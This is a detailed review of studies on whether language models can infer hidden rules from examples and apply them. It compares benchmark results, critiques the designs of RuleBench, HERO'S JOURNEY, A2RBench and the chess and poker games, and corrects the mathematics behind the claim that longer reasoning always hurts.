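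The test may not isolate induction as well as it seems to. A program applies the final rules, but to check a candidate rule against 680 pairs, the model has to apply it 680 times itself. Chen, Sætre and Miyao argue in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Inductive Reasoning Capabilities and Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that this is normal, since finding a rule is usually mixed with applying and validating it.

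### Examples that contain errors

*Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model ten examples, some of them wrong, and asks it to write the rule as a Python function. The prompt includes a warning that some examples may contain errors. A program then runs the function on ten new cases, and the task counts as solved only if all ten results are correct.

There are three kinds of task: adding numbers in base 7, 8 or 9, where the wrong examples are ordinary base-10 sums; ciphers that replace each letter with another; and 250 operations on lists of numbers. The Caesar cipher shifts the alphabet by a fixed number of places, Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and Keyboard maps the alphabet onto the order of keys on a keyboard.

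With one wrong example in ten, the models solved these shares of the tasks:

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | GPT-4o, SRR | DeepSeek-V3, direct | DeepSeek-V3, CoT | DeepSeek-V3, SRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7 | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 77.5% | 96% |
| Base 8 | 0% | 8% | 51% | 0% | 83% | 95% |
| Base 9 | 0% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 67.5% | 94% |
| Caesar | 75.3% | 85% | 85% | 24.3% | 80.5% | 86% |
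| Atbash | 34.7% | 20% | 52% | 15.3% | 26% | 52% |
| Keyboard | 3.7% | 4% | 9% | 15.7% | 5% | 11% |
| Lists | 36.9% | 40.4% | 57.2% | 40.8% | 52% | 64.8% |

Reasoning before writing the function raised the score in 12 of these 14 comparisons, sometimes by a very large margin. A program executed every function, so the gain came from finding better rules. This is some of the clearest evidence that a CoT prompt can help with rule induction.

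GPT-4o's score on Atbash fell from 48% to 27% with reasoning, even when every example was correct. Li and colleagues read the failed attempts and found that models had often mistaken Atbash and Keyboard for the better-known Caesar cipher. Reasoning may have given the models more opportunity to make this mistake, though the study doesn't test this directly.

In SRR (sample-steered rule refinement), the researchers' own method, the model writes several candidate functions, each from a different subset of the examples. A program runs every candidate on all the examples and keeps the one that fits best. The model then receives some of the examples this function gets wrong and tries to improve the function.

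Most of the benefit came from using the program to test candidate rules. On list tasks, GPT-4o solved 40.4% with a CoT prompt, 54% when the program only chose the best of the first attempts, and 57.2% after revisions. A majority vote over several chains of thought, with no program to test them, reached only 42.4%, so extra attempts explain little of the gain. GPT-4o could often produce a good rule but couldn't reliably pick it out from the others.

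Li and colleagues also report a *consistency score*, the share of tasks with the same outcome (solved or not) with and without errors in the examples. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65% of Atbash tasks in both conditions, but it solved 15 tasks only without errors and another 15 only with them, so its consistency score was 70%. If the outcomes in the two conditions had been unrelated, the score would have been about 55%.

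Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models match patterns rather than infer rules. But a model that samples its answers at random will also solve different tasks when it sees the same clean examples twice, and the consistency score doesn't separate that variation from the effect of the errors. The list tasks are better evidence that the errors have an effect, because R1 went from solving a task to failing it 25 times and from failing to solving only 6 times.

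### Applying a rule that the prompt states

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, tested how well models apply rules they are given. Each prompt in their benchmark, RuleBench, contains a question and the "if … then …" rule that applies to it, sometimes along with 2 or 30 irrelevant rules. The questions cover family relationships, harmful content, commonsense, science and mathematics, and Chinese criminal law.

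The seven models, which ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, usually did better when given the right rule, though irrelevant rules reduced the benefit. In mathematics, however, no model improved when given the theorem it needed.

Sun and colleagues then compared prompts with two demonstrations that included reasoning to prompts with two that didn't. In most cases, reasoning didn't help the models apply the rules. The researchers suggest that a chain of thought goes straight from question to answer, when the model should be trying each rule in turn. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also ran the comparison with only one rule in the prompt, so the model had no other rules to try.

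The tasks may offer a better explanation. Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helps most when a model has many steps to work through. In RuleBench's family questions, the rule already states the whole chain of relationships and its conclusion, so the model only has to match the names. The result is therefore weak evidence about rules that take many steps to apply. All of the models are also now old.

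To test whether the models used the rules or their own knowledge, Sun and colleagues changed the rules' conclusions to false ones. The models then had to give the false answers that the rules implied.

| Only the needed rule in the prompt | Family, true rule | Family, false rule | Harmful content, true rule | Harmful content, false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
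| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.7% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 37.5% | 99.7% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o was newer and more capable than GPT-3.5, so it could probably carry out a step that GPT-3.5 managed almost every time. A rule might imply, for instance, that a man is someone's daughter-in-law, and a model could reasonably treat this as an error in the prompt. Adding two irrelevant rules raised GPT-4o's score on the false content rules from 8.2% to 68.4%, which makes no sense if the score measures its ability to apply them. These failures seem more likely to come from conflicts between instructions and expectations, which also arise in ordinary instruction following.

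### Saying the rule and acting on it

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (June 2026) introduced HERO'S JOURNEY, a text game that uses the same hidden rules to measure both finding a rule and applying it. The player must defeat a guardian, who has a class (such as ranger) and a role (such as berserker). A hidden rule links the class and role to what the player must do. The prompt includes records of earlier journeys that follow the rule, mixed with four that follow no pattern.

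In half of the eight tasks, the rule determines which weapon to buy. It takes one of four forms:

- **Additive:** class and role each contribute a number, and the sum gives the weapon's size.
- **Compositional:** class determines the size and role determines the colour.
- **Conditional:** class determines whether role affects the size or the colour.
- **Override:** class determines the size, except that one role always requires the same weapon.

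The other four tasks use the same forms, but the rule governs the procedure. It may require the player to perform a ritual or drink a potion a certain number of times before or after buying the weapon.

Zheng and colleagues chose the records so that a player could work out the rule. In the compositional task, for example, there are three classes and three roles, and the records show six of the nine combinations. The records have to share classes and roles, because if the only ones were a ranger-prophet who needs a large red weapon and a captain-berserker who needs a short grey one, a player couldn't tell whether "large" came from the ranger or the prophet.

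The first score measures how accurately the model describes the rule in words. A judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, compares the description with the true rule and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. To check the judge, two people rated 99 descriptions, 33 for each number of points. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.80 and with the judge at 0.84 and 0.79, so the judge seems about as reliable as a person at this task. Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the models under test, but its descriptions got some of the lowest scores, so there is no sign of bias towards its own descriptions.

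The second score measures what the model does in the game. It multiplies the share of journeys that succeed by an efficiency score:

efficiency = (n / t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here t is the attempt on which the player succeeded, and n is the number of options someone would have to try to be certain of success. The formula gives 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last possible one. It gives 0.17 for success on the third of five attempts, although the paper's own example gives 0.42.

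Averaging the published results over each group of four tasks gives:

| | Weapon tasks: acting | Weapon tasks: stating the rule | Procedure tasks: acting | Procedure tasks: stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
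| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Trying the options in random order (calculated) | 0.30 | – | 0.39 | – |

People did better than every model over all eight tasks, by 0.13 in acting and 0.30 in stating the rule. On the weapon tasks, though, the two best models acted about as efficiently as people but described the rules much less well. Only seven people took part, so the human figures are rough.

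The last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the formula. A player who knows the n options and tries them in random order is equally likely to succeed on any attempt from 1 to n, which gives an average efficiency of 0.42 for three options and 0.29 for six. Guessing this way therefore scores above zero, which explains many of the cases in which a model acted fairly well without being able to state the rule. In the conditional weapon task, which has six options, Qwen, Gemini and Llama scored 0.29, 0.29 and 0.30 for acting and almost zero for stating the rule. On the procedure tasks, every model's average was lower than such a player's would be, though the player would need to know the possible procedures in advance.

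Zheng and colleagues offer the related explanation that models copy a weapon or procedure from the records. They tested GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B with different numbers of records. In the conditional weapon task, scores peaked when there were still too few records to reveal the rule, and the scores tracked the odds that copying would succeed. In four of the other tasks, scores generally rose until there were enough records to reveal the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models had inferred it.

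Models that stated the rule better also tended to apply it better, with a correlation of 0.54 across all models and tasks. The correlation was higher for weapon tasks (0.72) than for procedure tasks (0.36), and highest for people (0.85).

Zheng and colleagues also had two models name the right weapon or procedure in a single reply, without acting in the game. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 0.10 higher than its acting score on weapon tasks and 0.27 higher on procedure tasks, so it could often identify the right action but failed to carry it out efficiently. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy was 0.20 higher than its acting score on weapon tasks but 0.11 lower on procedure tasks. The lower result may come from the scoring, because the game allows several attempts and the single reply allows only one.

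Asking the models to write reasoning between actions, a method called ReAct, did not reliably help. Methods built for finding rules did better. In one of them, hypothesis refinement, the model proposes a rule and revises it when an example contradicts it. This raised Qwen's score on the compositional weapon task from 0.42 to 0.87. No method reliably improved scores on the procedure tasks.

All of these tests limited each reply to 512 tokens. If reasoning counted towards that limit, as it usually does, the models had very little room to reason, and Vasileva's results showed how much a tight limit can lower a score. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to what the same models could do with long reasoning.

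### Which half is weaker

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about whether models are worse at finding rules or applying them. In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) had models write a Python function from examples, then ran it in an interpreter, a method they call SolverLearner. According to bdtechtalks, in *Separating deductive and inductive reasoning in LLMs*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found rules almost perfectly this way but were poor at applying rules themselves, especially unfamiliar ones such as arithmetic in base 9 or 11.

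*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) found that models were usually better at applying a rule than at finding one. In the simplest task, the hidden rule was a linear function such as y = 20x − 13, and the model was given five pairs of x and y. From the examples alone, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right y for a new x 30% of the time. When the prompt stated the function, it was right 96% of the time.

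The rules to be applied were very different. Multiplying 15 by 20 and subtracting 13 is ordinary arithmetic, which is very common in training data, while addition in base 11 is rare. *Execution* also varied within Liu and colleagues' study. When they gave models a word list and grammar notes for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, most models could make little use of them in translation.

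Both studies found that a GPT-4 model could write down a simple rule from examples, so they disagree less about *induction* than the 30% score suggests. That score comes from answering directly, which required the model to find the function and calculate with it in one step. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the function down first, the function's two numbers were close to the true ones, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.85, and accuracy rose well above 30%. Stating the rule first is a short chain of thought, and it clearly helped here.

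Stating the rules didn't help when the rules were bad. GPT-3.5 got only 5 of 18 features of Kalamang grammar right, and GPT-4 Turbo got only 4. Using their own notes mostly didn't improve their translations.

Liu and colleagues found little relation between whether a model stated the right rule and whether it answered correctly from examples. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.001 on linear functions. The relation was also weak in a made-up language of colour words. A model may thus answer correctly without being able to state the rule, or state the rule without using it.

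*MIRAGE* (2024) suggests how this can happen. It found that models often need fewer examples to answer a new case than to state the correct rule, and that they tend to rely on examples that resemble the new case. If [5, 14] becomes [14, 5], a model can guess what happens to [6, 14] without any general rule. This works well when the new case is similar to the examples, but becomes riskier as the similarity decreases.

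The number of possible rules also matters. Two points determine a straight line, but InductionBench's harder settings allow millions of combinations, and models did badly on them even though a program applied the rules they wrote. An interpreter doesn't guarantee success on tasks like Cheng and colleagues' either. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with a CoT prompt wrote a correct function for base-7 addition only 3% of the time, even when all the examples were right. The prompts may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, since a model that knows it is looking for an unknown base has only one number to find.

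*MIR-Bench* (2025) tested SolverLearner on 300 functions, with between 16 and 1,024 examples of each. Writing code helped only some of the six models, and the code generally failed more often as the number of examples grew. For analogies, *LogiDynamics*, by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, found that stating a rule and then applying it generally worked better than answering directly. Separating the two steps seems to help when the model can state a good rule, but executing the rule perfectly helps less when the rule is harder to find.

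The most recent large comparison suggests that models are worse at finding a rule than at applying it. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models on 1,054 puzzles involving sequences, grids and cubes, and required them to state the rule as well as the answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 40.9%, followed by GPT-5 at 39.0%. On a smaller subset, people scored 68.5% and the best model 39.8%. A language model sorted the failures by cause, and for every model the most common cause was not finding the rule.

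Replacing the symbols in puzzles with others, such as "0" with "a", lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 41.3% to 23.6%, even though the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost less than 2 points, so not all models depend on familiar symbols.

Some of the scores may reflect problems with the test. GPT-5.2 scored 28.3%, well below the older GPT-5, and Qwen3-8B failed every puzzle while Qwen3-14B solved 14.2%. Differences in answer format or output limits could produce these results.

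The puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer. Ma and colleagues say each one has a provably unique solution, because a program checks that a second function can turn every output back into its input. That check shows that the rule never gives two inputs the same output, but more than one rule could still fit the examples.

For example, one of their own rules moves the item at position i of a list to position i × k, wrapping around at the end, where k is the smallest number above 1 that shares no factor with the list's length. For any list of odd length, k is 2. If all the examples had odd lengths, a solver could not infer from them that k should be 3 for a list of 14. A model that used 2 would send two items to the same position and might detect the error, but it would still have to guess how to fix it. Some of the failures to find the rule may therefore occur because the examples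 don't determine it.

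## Games with hidden rules

Asking GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to reason before answering helped them find rules in Li and colleagues' tests with faulty examples. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, however, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that models trained to reason found far fewer hidden rules than ordinary models did. They also offer a mathematical explanation of why long reasoning goes wrong, and prompts meant to fix it. The team first released the paper in May 2025 as *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, and the final NeurIPS version adds several checks.

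### Ordinary rules and invented ones

The study uses four games. Each combines ordinary rules, which are the same as or close to those of the usual game, with special rules that the researchers invented.

| Game | Rules in each record | Records | An ordinary rule | A special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 ordinary, 4 special | 225 | Move any number of squares diagonally | Swap places with a piece up to three squares away |
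| Poker (Texas Hold'em) | 2 ordinary, 2 special | 100 | A flush beats a straight | Alternating red and black cards count as a straight |
| Dice | 2 ordinary, 2 special | 36 | Three of a kind beats a pair | A prime total beats everything |
| Blackjack | 2 ordinary, 2 special | 36 | The higher total wins if nobody exceeds 21 | A prime total wins, even above 21 |

The records cover every combination of rules. Chess, for example, has six ordinary rules and six special ones, and each game uses four of each. There are 15 ways to choose each set of four, which gives 225 games. Each game has eight types of piece, and each type follows one rule.

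The model reads the record of one game and states the rules in words. It can't try a move of its own, as a player can in Bertolazzi and colleagues' category game. The prompt also forbids hedging, so if the model finds two possible rules, it has to pick one.

The conference slides by Jin and colleagues include a full chess record in which one piece goes from m9 to o7, then to m0, then to o2. The letter changes by two each time, and the number changes by two, seven and two. Only one of the twelve chess rules allows all three moves. Under that rule, the piece travels any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. The record runs to 26 rounds, although the paper describes the records as typically 10 to 12 moves long. The paper's figure can't be right for chess, because eight pieces that each move at least three times need at least 24 moves.

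GPT-4o then judges whether the model's answer means the same as the true rule. It gives three verdicts, and the majority counts. These are two of the paper's chess examples:

| True rule | Model's answer | GPT-4o's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Move any distance in a straight line, then one square diagonally | "The piece moves straight and then one square diagonally" | Match |
| Jump to the mirror-image square on the other side of the nearest blocking piece | "The piece teleports to a random mirrored position" | No match |

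### A large gap on the special rules

Most models stated over 90% of the ordinary rules correctly. Several of these are simply the moves of the king, knight, bishop and rook, so a model may have recognised them rather than inferred them. The special rules were much harder. Jin and colleagues publish detailed chess results for eight models, including two that they added for the final version. Averaging over the six rules of each kind gives:

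| Model | Reasoning model? | Ordinary rules | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 93% | 31% |
| o3 | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| o1 | Yes | 99% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | Yes | 97% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes | 96% | 14% |
| Grok-3-mini | Yes | 99% | 11% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 99% | 9% |

Each chess rule appears in 150 of the 225 games, so chance can't explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and o3. Jin and colleagues report similar gaps in the other games, but each dice or blackjack rule appears in only 18 records, so one failure changes a score by almost 6 points.

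The paper's text overstates the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models on the rule about moving two squares vertically. It reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached 55 to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25%. The detailed results match this for GPT-4o (57%) and o3 (21%), but DeepSeek-V3 scored 48% and R1 scored 34%, a gap of 14 points.

### Whether reasoning caused the gap

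Almost all of the evidence compares different models, which is the weakest of the three kinds of comparison for explaining why one does better. In three of the four original pairs, the reasoning model was also a small one. These pairs compared Grok-3-mini with Grok-2, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Max, and a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It is uncertain which version of R1 produced the original scores, because the appendix lists the same figures for the January 2025 release.

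The final version deals with part of this problem. The May 2025 release of R1 is a closer match for DeepSeek-V3, and it still scored only 17% on the special chess rules, against 31% for DeepSeek-V3. Jin and colleagues also compare GPT-4o with o1 and write that the two differ little in architecture, but OpenAI has not published either architecture, so outsiders can't check this. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be due only to size, but the models were also trained differently, and a long chain of thought is only one result of that difference.

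Running out of space for the answer is an unlikely explanation, since o3 stated 99% of the ordinary rules correctly from the same chess records.

In the only test that kept the weights fixed, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the chess records with and without a CoT prompt. Its average on the special rules rose only from 41.3% to 41.6%. They take this as a sign that adding a chain of thought to an ordinary model doesn't reproduce what happens in a reasoning model. However, the prompt was a poor test of reasoning before the answer, because it said: "First, extract the rule from the transcript. Then explain your reasoning." A model that follows these instructions writes the rule first and justifies it afterwards. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning written after the answer helps little.

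The study shows that several reasoning models did badly at this task, but it provides much less evidence about whether reasoning was the cause. The nine-task study by Zheng and colleagues is better designed to answer that question because it gives the same model both kinds of prompt.

### Rules that nobody tried out

Jin and colleagues never test a stated rule on a new case. They present this as a strength, because people also infer rules from what they observe without a separate test phase. But every score therefore depends on how GPT-4o compares two sentences.

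GPT-4o may reject a correct rule because of its wording. One example is the rule "any distance in a straight line, then one square diagonally". If "straight" means along a row or column, as in the ordinary rules, then on an open board this piece can reach every square in the neighbouring rows and columns, and no others. A model that described it as "moves to any square in the next row or column" would predict its moves correctly. A judge that compares meanings might well reject this description because it mentions neither a straight line nor a diagonal step. A program that listed the legal moves under both rules would produce the same list for each.

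The word "vertically" causes a similar problem. The piece that goes from m9 to o7, m0 and o2 follows its rule only if the letters run up and down the board. In two of the paper's examples of failed reasoning, the same rule produces moves from b1 to i3 and from b2 to e4, which fit only if the numbers run up and down. The researchers' software may have used both conventions. On an ordinary chessboard the letters mark columns, so a careful solver would describe the first piece as moving two squares sideways, and GPT-4o could mark that wrong.

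These problems affect every model, so they don't explain the gap unless they hurt reasoning models more, which might happen if reasoning models give more specific answers. The paper illustrates the difference between the two kinds of model with a poker game in which five consecutive primes beat three of a kind. GPT-4o answered that "a special pattern — likely based on prime numbers" beats three of a kind. This answer is vague and breaks the ban on hedging, but the researchers present it as a sign of inductive ability. After thinking for 2 minutes and 37 seconds, o3 answered that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. This rule is wrong, but it explains the result, since 2-3-5-7-J has five distinct ranks and a hand with three of a kind has at most three. The example doesn't make clear whether other hands in the record contradicted o3's rule.

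GPT-4o judged the answers but was also one of the models tested, and it got the highest published score. To check its judgments, Jin and colleagues had three people judge 100 rule descriptions without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The majority agreed with GPT-4o in all 100 cases. But all the descriptions came from o3, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o favours its own answers. The perfect agreement suggests that most of the cases were easy. The human judges accepted 60 of the 100 descriptions, far above o3's score on the special chess rules, so the sample probably contained many ordinary rules. Even if GPT-4o did favour its own answers, that would not explain why DeepSeek-V3 beat R1.

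### A model of how errors build up

To explain why reasoning might hurt, Jin and colleagues treat it as a series of small corrections. The right answer is a point y\*, and the model's belief after step k is another point, m_k. At each step the model poses a sub-question, receives some evidence g_k, and moves its belief part of the way that the evidence points:

g_k = α_k (y\* − m_{k−1}) + ε_k

m_k = m_{k−1} + γ_k g_k

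- α_k is the *alignment* of the sub-question. At 1, the evidence points straight at the right answer. At 0 it is useless, and below 0 it points away.
- ε_k is random noise, which averages zero and has variance σ².
- γ_k is the step size, between 0 and 1, which sets how far the model trusts the new evidence.

The paper links each part to a type of error. A *breakdown error* is a badly chosen sub-question (low or negative α), a *solving error* is a wrong answer to a sensible sub-question (the noise), and a *summary error* comes from stopping at the wrong step.

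Each step multiplies the remaining error by (1 − γα) and adds fresh noise. If α and γ stay constant, the expected squared error after N steps, E(N), therefore follows

E(N+1) = (1 − γα)² E(N) + γ²σ²

The central theorem is that error, E(N), is U-shaped. It falls until the number of reasoning steps reaches an optimum and then rises, so a model that reasons for too long will always do worse. *When More Reasoning is Actually Less*, a University of Illinois article from the researchers' own lab, presents the work as the theoretical foundation for why more reasoning can hurt.

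### The U-shape does not follow

A small calculation is enough to test the theorem. Let E(0) = 1, γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ² = 0.1. Each step then keeps 36% of the previous error and adds 0.025. The first column of results below uses these values, and the other columns change the alignment.

| Step | Constant alignment | Alignment varies at random | Extra error, Δ(N) | Alignment turns negative after step 3 |
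|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.410 | 0.025 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.183 | 0.019 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.012 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.178 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.240 |
| Limit | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.002 | none |

With constant alignment, the error falls at every step towards 0.025 / 0.64, or about 0.039. For any constant, positive α and γ, the error moves steadily towards its limit, falling if it starts above the limit and rising if it starts below.

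The paper gives a formula for the best stopping point in exactly this case. With ρ = 1 − γα, it is the first whole number at or above

ln[E(0)(1 − ρ²) / (γ²σ²)] / (2 |ln ρ|)

which is 3.17 here, so the model should stop at step 4. But steps 5 and 6 have lower errors than step 4. The derivation looks for the point where the slope of the curve changes sign, and the expression that is supposed to change sign doesn't contain the number of steps at all.

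The general proof has a related fault. The factor that shrinks the original error at each step also shrinks the noise left over from earlier steps, so the accumulated noise levels off at a finite limit, which a remark in the same appendix gives. The proof instead treats the accumulated noise as growing without limit, and concludes that it must eventually outweigh the progress.

The remaining term, Δ(N), is the extra error that arises because some sub-questions are better than others, which makes alignment vary at random with some variance τ². The theorem assumes without proof that Δ(N) never decreases. This assumption isn't enough to produce an upturn, because Δ(N) could be zero at every step, and the error would then fall steadily.

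The assumption can also be false. When alignment varies independently from step to step around an average ᾱ, the exact formula is

E(N+1) = [(1 − γᾱ)² + γ²τ²] E(N) + γ²σ²

This has the same form as before, with a slightly larger factor in front of E(N), so it can't produce a U-shape either. In the table, which uses τ² = 0.1, Δ(N) jumps to 0.025 at the first step and then falls almost to zero, because it depends mostly on the remaining error.

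The theorem still fails if the step size is allowed to change. If γ shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it meets all the theorem's conditions on the step size, and the error falls towards zero. Statisticians have used shrinking steps for this purpose since the 1950s in the Robbins-Monro method, which Jin and colleagues mention as related to their update rule.

Under other assumptions, the error can fall and then rise. This happens in the last column of the table, where the model generates good sub-questions for three steps and then misleading ones, with an alignment of −0.2. A systematic mistake that pulls the belief past the right answer towards a particular wrong one could have a similar effect. Either might describe some real chains of thought, but that would need evidence. The final version of the paper makes no substantive change to the theorem or its proof.

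Two results that don't depend on the theorem are evidence that more reasoning can hurt. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowers the accuracy of reasoning models. Fu and colleagues got a similar result for following constraints when they made a model keep thinking. The tasks in the first study were built to show the effect, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

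### Mistakes in the reasoning

Jin and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind wrong answers from R1, QwQ and Grok 3, with two people reviewing each failure. They divided solving errors into three types: misplaced arithmetic, generalising too soon from a few moves, and inventing a rule with no support in the record. Adding up the counts for the three models gives:

| | Chess | Poker | Dice | Blackjack |
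|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors counted | 3,659 | 445 | 151 | 191 |
| Breakdown | 5% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Solving: misplaced arithmetic | 50% | 47% | 58% | 47% |
| Solving: generalising too soon | 24% | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Solving: invented rule | 16% | 19% | 15% | 20% |
| Summary | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Solving errors made up 79 to 95% of all errors for every model and game, and misplaced arithmetic was always the most common type. In one chess example, a model calculated the straight-line distance from b1 to i3 as 7.28 and concluded that the piece could go anywhere within about 8 squares. The real rule was that the piece moves straight and then two squares vertically.

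That is a clear mistake, but the label fits the other games less well. All four special dice rules depend on arithmetic: a prime total, three prime numbers, alternating odd and even numbers, and a pair plus a die that differs by one. A model has to do arithmetic to find these rules, yet dice has the highest share of arithmetic labeled "misplaced". Some of these errors may have been reasonable attempts that used the wrong calculation.

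The two annotators agreed on 90 of 100 sampled cases, but that check covered only the three broad classes, not the types of solving error. The error counts are also hard to match to the scores. R1's chess results imply about 820 failed rules, while the researchers count 1,109 errors. Some failures may have received several labels, or the counts may include repeated runs.

At least one published example seems to be misclassified. The paper uses it to illustrate a summary error, in which the reasoning is right and only the final statement is wrong. In the example, a model explains a move from c3 to f4 as three squares to the right and then one diagonally. That would end on g4, so the reasoning was already wrong before the summary.

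A larger problem is that there is nothing to compare these errors with. GPT-4o failed 59% of the special chess rules but left no reasoning to read, so we can't tell whether it made the same mistakes. The counts describe how reasoning models go wrong, but they can't show that the same models would have done better with less reasoning. The errors also fit the theory badly, because it treats solving errors as random noise that averages out, while habitually using arithmetic is a consistent bias.

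### Three remedies

The researchers wrote a prompt to address each class of error:

- **Decomposition:** a template that tells the model to list the elements of the game, propose rules and then check them.
- **Solving:** text meant to steer the model away from arithmetic.
- **Summarisation:** an instruction to stop as soon as the answer is clear, with a limit of 1,000 tokens.

A fourth condition combined all three. These are the averages for the six special chess rules:

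| Model | No remedy | Decomposition | Solving | Summarisation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 22% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 18% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Grok-3-mini | 11% | 14% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 10% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

Jin and colleagues report gains of 20 to 40 points on the first three special rules in chess and dice. In chess, that range fits R1, which gained 27 to 36 points with the combined prompt, but is slightly low for o3, which gained 31 to 49. Grok-3-mini gained 35 points on one of those rules but only 9 and 15 on the other two, and QwQ gained 5 to 19. For both models, the solving prompt alone did slightly better than the combination. Jin and colleagues write that decomposition helps most in games like chess, but in these results it adds at most 5 points on average.

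Most of the improvement came from the solving prompt, possibly because it hints at the rules. The paper describes this prompt as worked examples, but the published version is a long first-person monologue about studying a game. It mentions alternating colours, mirrored types, a card that swaps position, and changes "centered around a pivot". These resemble the games' special rules, which include alternating card colours, a "mirror hand", a piece that swaps places and a piece that jumps to a symmetrical square. The prompt also includes the line "there's no need for math here". The decomposition prompt gives "a prime number sequence" as an example of a property to look for, which is nearly the answer to one of the poker rules.

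A simple control would have been to give GPT-4o the same prompts. If it had improved as much as o3 did, the prompts would be supplying information about the rules. Otherwise, the claim that they repair faulty reasoning would be much stronger. Without that control, the finding that o3 with the combined prompt (50%) beats GPT-4o without it (41%) doesn't mean much.

The summarisation prompt is more informative because it contains no hints about the games. It raised o3's average by 13 points, which is the study's best evidence that models can find more rules with shorter reasoning. The other three models gained between 3 and 8 points. The prompt also specifies clear and concise steps, so even here length wasn't the only thing that changed.

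Jin and colleagues also tried the combined remedy on mathematics. On 20 problems from the 2024 AIME contest, o3's accuracy rose from 45% to 65%, a difference of four problems, which could easily be chance.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments or run the same games with models from 2026. All eight models in the original comparison date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

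*Reason to Play* (2026), the most similar newer study, suggests the opposite. It had eight recent reasoning models play video games and counted the levels they solved. The conversation included each model's past observations and actions in both conditions, but its earlier reasoning in only one. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% of levels to 18%, and Qwen3.5-397B fell from 55% to 19%.

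At least one model seems to be an exception to the collapse that the paper calls uniform. Scores ranged from 11% to 65% with the reasoning and from 13% to 31% without it, so the model that scored 11% with reasoning must have scored at least 13% without it.

Each model was tested with and without its earlier reasoning, a comparison the chess results mostly lack. The task was different, though, because the models acted and saw what happened, and their score counted solved levels rather than correctly stated rules. Earlier reasoning also records what the model has already tried, so removing it takes away memory as well as a chain of thought.

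## Direct answers against written reasoning on nine pattern tasks

The game experiments mostly compared different models, so they couldn't show whether the reasoning itself lowered the scores. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng and colleagues changed only the prompt for each model. They tested 16 models, most from 2024, on 8,594 items from nine existing datasets. Each item contains demonstrations of a hidden rule and a new input. The researchers told the model either to answer "without any explanation" or to reason first. Both prompts used the same demonstrations, which included no worked reasoning.

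| Task | What the model must do | Demonstrations | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of symbols | 2–10 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | The same, with smaller grids | 2–8 | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | The same, with a single row | 3 | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | Supply the missing symbol in a row | 2 | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 3 | 44.6% | 38.8% |
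| SCAN | Turn an English command into a series of actions | 5–8 | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | Translate one set of made-up words into another | 14 | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| COGS | Turn an English sentence into logical notation | 10 | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | Translate English into an artificial language | 4 | 37.7% | 34.2% |

The scores are averages over all 16 models, except on ARC, where the puzzles were too long for two of them.

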